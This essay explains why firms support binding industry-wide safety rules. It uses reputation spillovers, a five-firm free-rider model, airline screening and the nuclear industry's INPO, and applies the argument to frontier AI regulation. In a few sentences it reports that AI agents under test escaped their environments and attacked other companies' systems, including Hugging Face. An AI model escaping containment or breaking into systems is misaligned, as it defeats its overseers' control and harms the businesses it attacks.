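# Why firms support safety rules that bind their whole industry

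## What firms in one industry share when one of them has an accident

Firms in dangerous industries sometimes ask governments to regulate them through a binding standard. This is a safety rule that every firm in an industry must follow, backed by a penalty that no firm can escape by declining to join. The question of whether to support such rules has come up in nuclear power, biological research and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

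In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to make testing, independent assessment and incident reporting compulsory, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). The request is puzzling because safety rules cost money. A firm that has to test a product for longer, pay outside inspectors and report its own mishaps will sell later and earn less, and a firm that wants to take these precautions can do so without a law. According to an opinion article in The National, common rules protect each AI company from being the only one to bear the cost of restraint. That explains why a firm that has decided on restraint would want the same from its competitors, but not why it would want restraint in the first place. One explanation starts with how an accident at one firm affects the others.

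A spillover loss is the cost that one firm's accident puts on other firms in its industry. The case that writers on the subject cite most readily is Bhopal, the Indian city where methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant on 3 December 1984 and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), a study of the US chemical industry before and after the leak, Barnett and King collected managers' statements about it. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called it an industry issue and not a Carbide issue, as one would expect from the head of the company at fault. Better evidence comes from a competitor, Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, who recalled that Bhopal made everybody understand that a company with the best performance in the world would still suffer from another company's accident.

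Trouble at one firm can also help its competitors, who pick up its customers. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, describe both effects in American brewing. When one state prohibited alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighbouring states, but when too many neighbouring areas had prohibition, the number of local breweries fell because the whole trade had begun to look illegitimate. A firm's spillover loss is therefore what it loses through shared suspicion minus any business it gains from the firm in trouble.

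### Four channels

Customers and investors may lose trust in the whole industry. In an example from Barnett and King, news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms whose produce was clean. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent, according to market research that Yue and Ingram cite. Investors mark down a firm's shares when they think customers and governments will react to an accident at another firm in ways that cut its sales or raise its costs. The fall in share prices therefore largely reflects losses that investors expect from those reactions, and adding it to those losses would count the same money twice.

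Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, described this chain to prospective shareholders in 2026. In the filing for its share offering, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. Companies have to disclose the risks they face before selling shares, and this filing had 93 pages of them. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's managers recognise the spillover loss, but it doesn't show how large that loss would be.

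After an accident, regulators can impose a ban, a pause, a new rule or a funding stop on the whole industry, including firms that had no accident. The US government charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for Superfund, its programme for cleaning up toxic waste dumps, because it could not find out which firms had contributed to them. Restrictions can also last for years. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that US regulators had approved no new nuclear power plant since the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. They attributed this to the deep public concern that the accident caused, though there may well have been other reasons for a gap of almost thirty years. A milder response is closer scrutiny. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, small lapses in airline security that had previously gone unnoticed drew press coverage and calls for stricter procedures, which raised costs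 for every airline.

Insurers can raise prices, reduce cover or withdraw. After Bhopal, a broker complained that the leak had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", even to chemical businesses that posed no hazard to the public. Something similar may be happening in AI. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon explained that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. In August 2026, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that insurers were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had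 escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

Sources disagree about how far insurers have retreated from covering AI. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* says that most large insurers have adopted an exclusion for generative AI, or something broader, in general liability policies. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes the same exclusion as an option that insurers such as Chubb may use in future, and reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has threatened to steer clients away from insurers that impose one. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, finds that exclusions are not yet widespread in cyber insurance. Many of these policies cover businesses that use AI, so exclusions would affect developers indirectly, by making customers hesitate to buy products they cannot insure. Insurers may also limit cover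 before any accident happens. In the 1950s none would offer unlimited cover for a nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A refusal to insure is therefore weak evidence of a spillover loss unless it follows a particular accident.

Finally, protesters often choose targets without regard to fault. Campaigners against bad working conditions in the coffee, shoe and clothing trades targeted Starbucks, Nike and the television presenter Kathie Lee Gifford, whose suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did, and in some cases better. Using data on corporate boycotts, King and McDonnell (2015) found in *Good Firms, Good Targets* that firms that cultivate a responsible image make themselves more vulnerable to activists. They suggest that activists target such firms for the publicity. Yue and Ingram point to research that describes responsible firms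 as soft targets that are more likely to give in.

AI companies have also faced protests together after an incident at one of them, but it is hard to say how much of the protest any one incident caused, because people who object to the technology itself will march on every developer with or without an accident. In September 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by its models, dozens of people marched from its San Francisco headquarters to Anthropic's offices (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026). The organisers, Stop the AI Race, had already marched past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July with a single demand for every major laboratory (Financial Express, *'Stop AI Race'*, 2026). In November, Anthropic's stock market debut prompted another protest at the company (Katsuyama, *Anthropic's Wall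 Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, 2026).

### Why outsiders treat firms alike

An accident at one firm harms careful firms in the same industry largely because outsiders usually cannot see which firms are careful. Safety depends on maintenance, staffing and testing inside each company's sites, and comparing companies requires expert knowledge and access. Regulators have some of both, but customers and campaigners have very little. Yue and Ingram add that people overestimate how typical extreme events are, so one catastrophe can outweigh years of operation without accidents at other firms.

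Unfamiliar technology makes this worse. Barnett and King quote the psychologists Slovic and Weber, who observe that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains. A small mishap at a nuclear waste store, or in a laboratory that works with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources), can cause enormous alarm if people think it signals catastrophes to come.

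Treating firms alike is sometimes reasonable, however, because companies in one industry use similar equipment and methods, so a failure at one is some evidence about the rest. If an accident exposes a defect that every firm shares, the other firms lose sales because of their own risk, which the public has only just noticed. This differs from a careful firm suffering for a careless one, though the effect on sales may look the same.

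Regulators also have a more practical motive for common rules, which are cheaper to run than a separate rule for each company and leave less room for corruption. US limits on water pollution, for instance, often follow industry-wide guidelines.

Management scholars use the term "reputation commons" for the public trust that firms in an industry share because outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. The word "commons" recalls the shared pasture of economic theory, where each herder has reason to add one more animal because he keeps the whole gain but shares the damage with the others. Similarly, a firm that cuts its safety budget keeps all the savings, but its competitors bear part of the damage if an accident follows. Economists call a firm a free rider when it benefits from other firms' safety spending without contributing its own.

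*Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, one whose level depends on the worst contributor. If so, a careful company cannot make up for a careless one by spending more on its own plants. It has to change the careless company's behaviour, but that company may not trust its motives. After a 1995 scandal over a sweatshop in El Monte, California, some clothing firms tried to form an alliance against sweatshops, but they failed because competitors suspected a commercial manoeuvre.

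### Who writes the rule, who checks and who punishes

The loosest arrangement is a voluntary code, a set of safety promises that firms write, usually through a trade association, and can adopt or drop without legal penalty. Each firm checks its own compliance or pays an outsider to do so, and a firm that breaks a promise faces bad publicity or, at most, the loss of membership. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme started this way. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as an attempt, begun in 1989, to improve the industry's reputation by dealing with safety and environmental concerns voluntarily. Critics soon objected that no third party certified compliance.

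The main federal arrangement for AI in the United States is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It provides for internal and external safety auditors. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline makes the commitment more precise, but it creates a binding standard only if companies that miss it face a penalty.

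A self-regulatory body is an organisation that an industry runs or funds and that sets rules for its members, with or without government oversight. Its own inspectors check compliance, and it can sanction or expel members that break the rules. The New York Clearing House Association, a club of commercial banks, had all of these powers, and Yue and Ingram credit it with keeping its members prudent and limiting the spread of mistrust during bank panics. American nuclear operators set up their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

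In many industries, antitrust law bars a central body from controlling and punishing competing firms. Expulsion deters a firm only if outsiders treat non-members worse. The Tuck School of Business paper *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* finds that effective programmes therefore rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

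Under a statute, a legislature writes the rule or instructs an agency to write it. Officials or legally required auditors check compliance, and an agency or a court punishes violations. Firms cannot opt out of a statute, though they may still write part of its content. As Tam explains in *United States*, a survey of the new rules, California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which they write themselves, and to report critical incidents. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. The main demand in a coalition letter to the Senate, published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), was that government, not the AI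 companies, should set the standards.

### Three industries and four positions

Nuclear utilities run reactors under licence from a national regulator and use closely related technology. A serious accident at one plant makes people ask whether all the others are safe, as happened in the United States after Three Mile Island.

Biological research includes work on dangerous pathogens and altered genes, which people fear could escape from the laboratory. Many biology laboratories belong to universities or governments rather than firms, so they have no shares and sell nothing. When one laboratory has an accident, the others lose through pauses in research, new rules and lost grants.

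Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and data. Developers sell to businesses in almost every trade, so an accident at one of them could alarm customers far outside the AI industry.

People disagree about why a firm would support a binding safety standard and whether it needs one. Some argue that a careful firm wants the standard because a careless competitor's accident can cause it losses too, and firms would free ride on anything weaker. Others answer that this shared danger gives firms enough reason to police one another through a self-regulatory body, without a statute. A more suspicious view is that established firms back safety rules because the rules raise their competitors'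 costs more than their own. Still others think the law should make the firm at fault pay for the harm it does and leave the rest alone.

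## The argument for rules that bind every firm

The case for a binding standard starts from the idea that people may not contribute to something even when they would all gain from it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) wrote about unions, lobbies and other groups whose work benefits every member, including those who did nothing to help. He argued that self-interested people will not contribute to such work unless the group is quite small or "there is coercion or some other special device" (quoted by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom). An industry's good reputation likewise benefits all its firms, so each is tempted to free ride on the others' safety spending.

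The biologist Garrett Hardin took a similar view of shared pastures. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), he proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", by which he meant rules that people accept for themselves because the same rules bind everybody else. One of his examples was the law against robbing banks.

In a 2002 chapter that Barnett and King cite, King, Lenox and Barnett applied this reasoning to the reputation commons. As in Hardin's bargain, a firm that asks for a law against its own carelessness accepts coercion because its competitors will face it too.

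### Five firms with one reputation

Suppose an industry has N firms. Each can pay c a year for safety measures that cut its annual chance of an accident from p to q. An accident costs L to the firm that has it, in wrecked equipment and lost output. It also costs S to every firm in the industry, including the one that had the accident. For the competitors, S is the spillover loss. This simple model is related to the one in *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012), which studies accidents in industries with a shared reputation.

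By paying, a firm lowers its own chance of an accident by p − q, and an accident would have cost it both L and S. With no law or agreement to oblige it, the firm will pay only if

(p − q)(L + S) > c.

The industry as a whole avoids S once for each of its N firms, so it gains whenever

(p − q)(L + NS) > c.

A firm has no financial reason to buy safety measures that cost more than they are worth to it, even when the industry as a whole would gain more than they cost.

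In a hypothetical industry of five firms, p is 4 percent and q is 1 percent, while L is 100, S is 200 and c is 20, all in millions of dollars. A firm that pays the 20 saves itself 3 percent of L + S, or 9 a year, so paying isn't worthwhile for the firm alone. But its payment saves the industry as a whole 3 percent of L + 5S, or 33 a year, which is more than the cost.

If no firm pays for the safety measures, the five firms together expect 0.2 accidents a year. Each firm then expects to lose 44, of which 40 comes from the industry's accidents (0.2 × 200) and 4 is direct damage from its own (4 percent of 100). If all five pay, they expect 0.05 accidents a year, and each firm's expected cost falls to 31, made up of 20 for the measures, 10 from the industry's accidents and 1 in direct damage from its own. The same arithmetic gives the costs when only some of them pay.

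| Firms that pay | Yearly cost to each firm that pays | Yearly cost to each firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 44 |
| 1 | 55 | 38 |
| 2 | 49 | 32 |
| 3 | 43 | 26 |
| 4 | 37 | 20 |
| 5 | 31 | – |

A firm that pays alone bears 55, and one that refuses alone bears 20. Whatever the others do, a firm saves 11 by refusing, because it keeps the 20 it would have paid and adds only 9 to its expected losses. All five firms have the same reason to refuse, but if they all do, each bears 44 instead of the 31 it would bear if all paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Olson's problem as a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

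In the example, a binding standard leaves a firm 13 a year better off. Its own compliance costs it a net 11, but each of its four competitors saves it 6 (3 percent of 200) by complying, for a total of 24. The firm wins no customers and hurts no rival, and it benefits even if it doesn't care about the public.

### Penalties and outsiders

A penalty of more than 11 a year for refusing would lead a firm to pay. If the penalty is 12, the only firm to refuse bears a cost of 32 instead of 20, so it does better to pay and bear 31. If none of the others pays, refusing costs it 56 and paying costs it 55, so it still does better to pay. The penalty has to be larger if inspectors miss some offenders, and it has to exceed 44 if they catch only one in four.

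A subsidy as large as the fine would work equally well, as Kunreuther and Heal (2002) point out in *Interdependent Security*, but somebody would have to pay it every year, whereas firms that comply never pay the fine. Courts could also change the incentive by making the firm at fault pay for its competitors' losses as well as its own.

A voluntary code could also set a penalty of 12, but a firm that doesn't want to pay can leave. Suppose three of the five firms join such a code and keep to it. Each member bears a cost of 43 and each outsider 26. Compared with an industry where nobody pays, each member gains only 1, while each outsider gains 18 without spending anything.

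A code is worthwhile only if at least three firms join, since two firms on their own would bear 49 each. A three-firm code may hold together without penalties, because members who expect it to collapse if anyone leaves would bear 43 by staying and 44 by leaving. Lenox cites a similar result by Segerson and Dawson, that fear of the programme's failure can keep some firms in, provided membership costs them less than the regulation or public sanctions that would follow a collapse.

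The members have a strong interest in a law that also binds the outsiders, because it would cut each member's cost from 43 to 31. It would raise each outsider's cost from 26 to 31. One would therefore expect firms that already spend heavily on safety to ask for the law, and firms that spend little to resist it. But an outsider that expected the code to break down would prefer the law, because its cost would be 31 instead of 44. A firm's response to a proposed law may depend less on what the law costs than on what the firm thinks will happen without it.

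The argument explains why firms accept binding rules better than it explains why they campaign for them. Campaigning for a law is also a collective good, since every firm benefits from the law whether or not it helped to pay for the campaign. Olson's problem therefore arises before the law is even passed. In a group of five this may not matter much, because a firm that stands to gain 12 or 13 a year might pay for the lobbying by itself. In an industry of several hundred small firms, every firm could want the law without any of them lobbying for it.

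### When one firm's care depends on another's

In the five-firm example, paying is worth 9 whatever the others do, because every accident adds the same loss. Kunreuther and Heal studied a case in which the value of care depends on how careful the others are. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag that held it had started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and London, and neither of those two airports had inspected it. Airlines other than El Al did not then screen bags transferred from other airlines, so an airline that checked all its own passengers' luggage could still lose a plane through somebody else's negligence.

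In their numerical example, two airlines each stand to lose 1,000 if a bomb explodes on one of their planes. An airline without screening has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10 percent chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens its bags, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because there is a 10 percent chance that a bomb from the other airline will destroy the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280.

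This is a coordination problem. Once both airlines screen, neither wants to stop, so a law only has to get them both to start. A fine a little above 5 would be enough. Kunreuther and Heal argue that if firms have failed to invest only because each believed the others wouldn't, regulation is desirable from the firms' own point of view.

A rule may not have to bind every firm. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extended the model to airlines with different costs and risks. They found that one airline's decision to invest can sometimes make investing worthwhile for all the others. When no single firm has that much influence, a small group may, and Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, showed that the smallest such group is also the cheapest to win over. A government that could identify those firms might need to persuade only them.

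That objection to binding every firm is serious, but it applies to fewer industries than it might seem. In the two-airline model, both outcomes are stable only if the cost of screening falls within a band whose width is the loss multiplied by both probabilities. The band runs from 180 to 200 when the chances are 20 and 10 percent, but it would be only 0.1 wide if they were 1 percent each. In the five-firm example there is no such band, and no firm can change another's decision by going first.

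Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require baggage screening and let members enforce the rule by refusing bags from any airline that did not comply. A chemical company has no similar way to stop a competitor's bad name from harming its own. Shared reputation is closer to their example of a computer network, where one infected machine can damage all the others. In a large network where nobody else has protection, protecting one computer is worth almost nothing, because a virus will almost certainly reach it from another machine. Similarly, a careful firm might gain almost nothing from its own precautions if its competitors were so reckless that the whole industry was almost certain to be permanently banned.

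Baniak and Grajzl make the opposite assumption, that each further accident harms the industry more than the last, because an industry faces closer scrutiny after a crisis. Care is then worth most when many competitors are careless, and identical firms may split, with some paying for precautions and others not. Which assumption is right depends on how the public and regulators behave. Baniak and Grajzl's holds if alarm builds up gradually, but if the first disaster closes the industry, a second can do little further harm.

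### How large the spillover has to be

The argument holds only when spillover losses fall within a certain range. If S is 50 instead of 200, a firm in the example expects to lose 14 a year when nobody pays and 23.5 when everybody does, so all five would oppose the rule. The industry starts to gain from the rule only when S passes about 113. Above about 567, each firm would buy safety on its own, so a rule adds nothing. Baniak and Grajzl reach the same general result, that no firm invests when reputation effects are very weak and every firm does when they are very strong. A firm that says an accident anywhere would destroy it has therefore given a good reason for its own caution, but to justify a law it also needs to explain why its competitors, who face the same danger, would not be careful too.

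The best-known theory of shared reputation may help explain why S could be large. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), the economist Jean Tirole argued that a group has a reputation of its own only when outsiders see its members' past conduct imperfectly. If outsiders saw it perfectly, they would judge each member on its own record and ignore the group. If they saw none of it, no member would have a reason to behave well.

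Accident records fit this description. In the five-firm example, about two thirds of careless firms would go ten years without an accident, and so would about 90 percent of careful ones. A decade without accidents therefore gives a customer very little evidence of whether a firm is careful.

Tirole also found that a bad reputation can outlast the people who earned it. In his model of corruption, a single period in which the gains from cheating are unusually high can leave a society corrupt for good. With their records spoiled, those who cheated have less reason to be honest afterwards. Newcomers are distrusted because of the earlier cheating, so they gain little from honesty and start to cheat as well. A short crackdown has no such lasting effect, though he warned that this was an example, not a general theorem. If safety works in the same way, S should include years of lost trust as well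 as the immediate fall in sales.

Tirole applied the idea to people in societies and single firms, and management scholars later extended it to companies in an industry. An employer can see more than customers do and can dismiss workers who damage the firm's name. An industry has no employer to dismiss a careless company, and unless it finds a substitute, only a regulator that grants licences can remove one. The case for a binding standard is therefore stronger in an industry than inside a firm.

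Some industries are more exposed to sanctions from outsiders than others. Baniak and Grajzl, drawing on King, Lenox and Barnett, note that outsiders find it hard to organise sanctions when they are numerous, scattered and unlike one another. Concentrated industries may be able to use their market power to resist, and industries that sell mainly to other businesses attract less public attention.

If a competitor's accident mainly sends its customers to other firms in the industry, those firms gain from it. Each firm would then want to be careful itself and have careless competitors, so it would need some other motive to ask for a rule that made them safer. Only measurement can show whether other firms in a given industry gain or lose more from an accident.

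An industry can also reduce S without making anything safer, for instance through advertising, lobbying or keeping accidents quiet. If the five firms halve S from 200 to 100 while none of them pays for safety, each saves 20 a year. A safety rule would then raise each firm's cost from 24 to 26, so an industry that has reassured the public may lose interest in regulation.

### Unequal firms and poor rules

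Firms in a real industry differ in size, and a large firm has more sales to lose when an accident scares customers. If the industry's total spillover loss per accident stays at 1,000, but one large firm bears 600 of it and four small firms bear 100 each, the large firm will spend the 20 on safety even without a rule, because doing so saves it 21 (3 percent of 700). A small firm would save only 6, so it won't spend the 20. The total cost is then 123 a year for the large firm and 21 for each small one.

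A binding standard would lower the large firm's cost to 51 but raise each small firm's to 26, which is more than the 24 each would bear if no firm took precautions. The industry as a whole would still gain 52, but nearly every firm would have a reason to vote against the standard.

The large firm could instead pay the small firms to take precautions. Each small firm that does so saves it 18 a year and needs only a little more than 14 to be willing, so the large firm would still come out ahead, as long as it could check that the money was spent on safety. Otherwise it carries a burden for the rest, which fits Lenox's finding that the free riders on the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme tended to be smaller firms or firms that made few chemicals.

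An established firm that only wanted to burden its small rivals would ask for the same law, so small firms' opposition to a rule does not show why large firms support it. The example also assumes that the safety measures cost a large firm no more than a small one. That is plausible for testing a design, which a firm does once, but much less so for equipment it must install at every plant.

Costs may differ for reasons other than size. If the measures would cost one firm 40 instead of 20, making it comply would cost 7 more than the 33 it saves the industry. A uniform rule imposes this kind of loss whenever a firm has unusually high costs. A penalty of 12 would avoid the loss because such a firm would rather pay than comply, but the firm would remain dangerous to everyone else. Lawmakers have to choose between a lower total cost and the assurance that no firm is careless.

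These figures assume that a rule prevents accidents. If firms spend the 20 mostly on paperwork and their chance of an accident falls only to 3 percent, the yearly cost to each is 53, compared with 44 without a rule. The industry gains only if the chance falls below about 2.2 percent. Firms that expect a clumsy regulator may therefore oppose a law even if they accept the argument so far. Kunreuther and Heal propose combining outside inspection with insurance and letting each firm draw up its own plan for meeting the standard. That could reduce the paperwork, but it would rely more on inspectors' judgement.

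A common standard may also tie the firms' reputations together more closely. An accident at a firm that had passed its inspection would cast doubt on the inspection, and therefore on every other firm that had passed. In the five-firm example, the rule would do the industry more harm than good only if this effect raised the spillover loss from 200 to more than 460.

### Harm to the public

So far the model includes only firms' losses, but an accident can also kill neighbours, poison a river or make a town uninhabitable. Suppose each accident does 2,000 of uncompensated damage to people outside the industry. Cutting a firm's chance of an accident from 4 to 1 percent then saves these people 60 a year, on top of the 33 it saves the industry. Because the rule benefits both competitors and the public, a firm that asks for it can truthfully say that it protects everyone.

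Their interests diverge when a stricter rule is proposed. If another 10 a year per firm would reduce the chance from 1 percent to half a percent, the industry would save 5.5 and the public 10. The stricter rule is worth having because it saves 15.5 for a cost of 10, but every firm would lose money from it. Companies that asked for the weaker standard are therefore likely to oppose the stronger one, and they may be sincere both times. Building codes are a parallel case. Kunreuther and Heal observe that when a building collapses, other people suffer economic losses that its owner may not have considered, which can justify a stricter code than owners would choose.

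Firms can also want more safety than the public needs. When customers desert one industry, they often spend the money in another, so part of the first industry's loss is a gain elsewhere. Baniak and Grajzl therefore count only part of the reputational loss as a cost to society. They always count some of it, because switching is costly for customers and workers. If an accident did only 100 of public harm, and nine tenths of the industry's spillover loss became profit in other industries, each firm's precautions would save society 9 a year and cost 20. The five firms would still gain from making them compulsory. This may happen where people fear a technology far more than its record warrants.

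### Firms that meet again every year

The five firms in the example choose once, but firms in a real industry meet year after year and can respond to what others did. Suppose each of the five agrees to pay until another firm stops, and then to stop for good. A firm that breaks the agreement saves 11 in the first year but bears costs of 44 instead of 31 in every later year. A firm will therefore keep the agreement if it values next year's money at more than about 46 percent of this year's, as most companies do. No law is needed, provided that the other firms notice when one stops paying.

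If a firm values each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's, the threat still deters cheating as long as the other firms discover it within seven years. Three in four careless firms would go seven years without an accident, so the firms would have to inspect each other rather than wait for one.

A harder problem is that firms may not believe the threat. If one firm stops paying, the other four bear 37 each if they carry on and 44 if they give up, so they would rather let the offender go unpunished. If a second firm stops, the remaining three bear 43 each by carrying on, which is still less than 44. Only if a third stops would the last two rather give up. The industry could easily settle with three firms paying and two free riding.

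Punishment works better if it hurts only the offender. Lenox gives examples from trades that governed themselves. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean shunned members who broke their commercial code. Ostrom collected cases of communities that had protected fisheries, forests and groundwater in this way, and her work did much to weaken the belief that only a government could protect them. According to Barnett and King's account of her work, such arrangements could succeed when people were able to negotiate common rules, see whether others kept them and enforce them.

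Barnett and King point out that the communities she studied shared physical resources, and that few modern industries do. A fisherman who breaks the rules still needs the fishery, and his neighbours can punish him by destroying his traps. Companies may not destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law stops them from jointly boycotting a competitor.

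## The argument for self-policing, and nuclear power's example

American nuclear utilities found ways to punish a careless company without touching its property or boycotting it. They inspect each other's plants, show the results to each other's chief executives, and own an insurer that considers the results when it sets premiums. They do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a self-regulatory body they founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* traces how nuclear safety changed after the accident and treats the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

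In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout writes that the nuclear utilities quickly realised they were "hostages of each other" and would have to police one another to protect their shared reputation. Supporters of a binding standard agree with supporters of self-policing that firms share this danger, but the two sides disagree about who can best make a careless firm change.

In the five-firm example, bringing one careless firm into line saves its four competitors a total of 24 million dollars a year. They can therefore afford to pay for inspectors, and they have good reason to choose strict ones. They also know more than officials do. An engineer who has run a control room can tell within days whether a crew is sloppy, and can say so without citing a broken rule. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, cites a finding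 by Congress's auditors that plant operators, not government inspectors, were the first to identify all 16 significant events that the federal regulator reported for 1993. The report used this finding to criticise the regulator, but it is equally good evidence that the people who know most about a plant's faults work in the industry.

But knowing that they shared a fate was not enough to make the utilities act. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, report that supporters of nuclear power understood in the 1950s that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. In 1975 Congress gave the utilities a direct financial stake in each other's safety by requiring every reactor operator to contribute if an accident anywhere in the country cost more than the plant's own insurance would cover. Trout points out that even this did not produce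 an effective self-regulatory body. The utilities set one up only after a major accident.

### How INPO works

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. About every two years, a team spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching crews work, interviewing staff and reviewing maintenance records. Some members are on loan from other utilities. They know what a well-run plant looks like, and they take home the good ideas they find.

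After the visit, INPO gives the plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5, and sends the company a list of recommendations. It publishes neither. But once a year INPO's president shows the industry's assembled chief executives how each plant has done, by name. An executive whose plant has done badly then has to face the heads of other companies that the plant could harm. Rees calls this communal pressure. If the plant still doesn't improve, INPO writes to its chief executive and eventually to the board of directors.

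Utilities also have a financial reason to belong to INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders, insures their plants against damage. According to Trout, a utility has to belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect its premium. Since federal rules require reactor owners to carry property insurance and NEIL is the main seller, a utility that left INPO would have trouble keeping its licence. Membership is therefore only formally voluntary. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had nothing comparable when it began.

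The utilities' ownership of the insurer matters because an ordinary insurer has no reason to care about an industry's reputation. Suppose an ordinary insurer covered the direct damage of 100 in the five-firm example. Precautions by one firm would save the insurer 3 a year, so it could offer the firm a discount of 3. But the firm would save that 3 even without insurance, so its total gain from precautions is still 9, and it won't spend 20 on them. In a mutual, the other four firms are part-owners and could vote to surcharge it by more than the 11 it saves by refusing, which would be enough to change its mind.

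The record of nuclear insurance gives this some support. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool owned by ordinary insurance companies, was already covering the utilities' liability to the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout thinks the pool made a real effort to monitor its customers, but he takes the accident as a sign that mutuals are better at solving an industry's collective problems. A single accident is weak evidence for that, though he also notes that most of the prominent cases of insurers making their customers safer involved mutuals.

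INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Trout describes one case in which INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC and so got two senior executives dismissed from a company that owned a nuclear plant. He also cites Gunningham and Rees, who argue that the utilities keep policing themselves partly because they fear stricter regulation if they stop. INPO's record therefore can't show what an industry would do without a regulator.

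### Peach Bottom

In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) operated the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, downriver from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, records that an INPO study in December 1985 found the company's performance still declining. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to PECO's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

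The plant went on running for more than a year. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered PECO to shut down both reactors after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. In a much harsher report, INPO then called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and Pate blamed a major breakdown in management (TMIA, 2019). PECO's president, John H. Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988. The first of the two reactors did not restart until 1989.

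INPO had recognised the trouble, and its head told PECO's chairman about it in a private letter 14 months before the shutdown. That supports the claim that peers are good at spotting a badly run plant. But INPO couldn't make PECO fix the problem, and the reactors kept running with crews that were not fit to run them.

INPO's opinion carried more weight once the government had closed the plant. PECO was losing money every day, and to restart the plant it had to persuade the NRC that its managers could be trusted. A damning report from the rest of the industry made that much harder. The dismissals Trout describes may well be the ones at this plant, although he doesn't name it. If so, a regulator that could keep the reactors shut helped the utilities get rid of the managers they objected to.

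### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors have performed better since INPO began its work. In 1980 they produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year, and by the early 2000s they produced about 90 percent. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer.

These figures measure reliability, not quite safety, since a plant can run without interruption because its managers are ignoring a leak. Insurance premiums are a better guide to the risk of a serious accident. Trout cites a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to calculate how often they expected a reactor core to be damaged. It arrived at about once in 400 years of operation per reactor, fifty times the government's estimated rate of once in 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. At that rate, 100 reactors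 would have about ten such accidents in 40 years. The United States has had roughly that many reactors for that long, and none of its commercial plants has had core damage since Three Mile Island. Insurers may have charged extra because they were uncertain, but it is hard to explain the whole difference that way, so the plants probably did become much safer.

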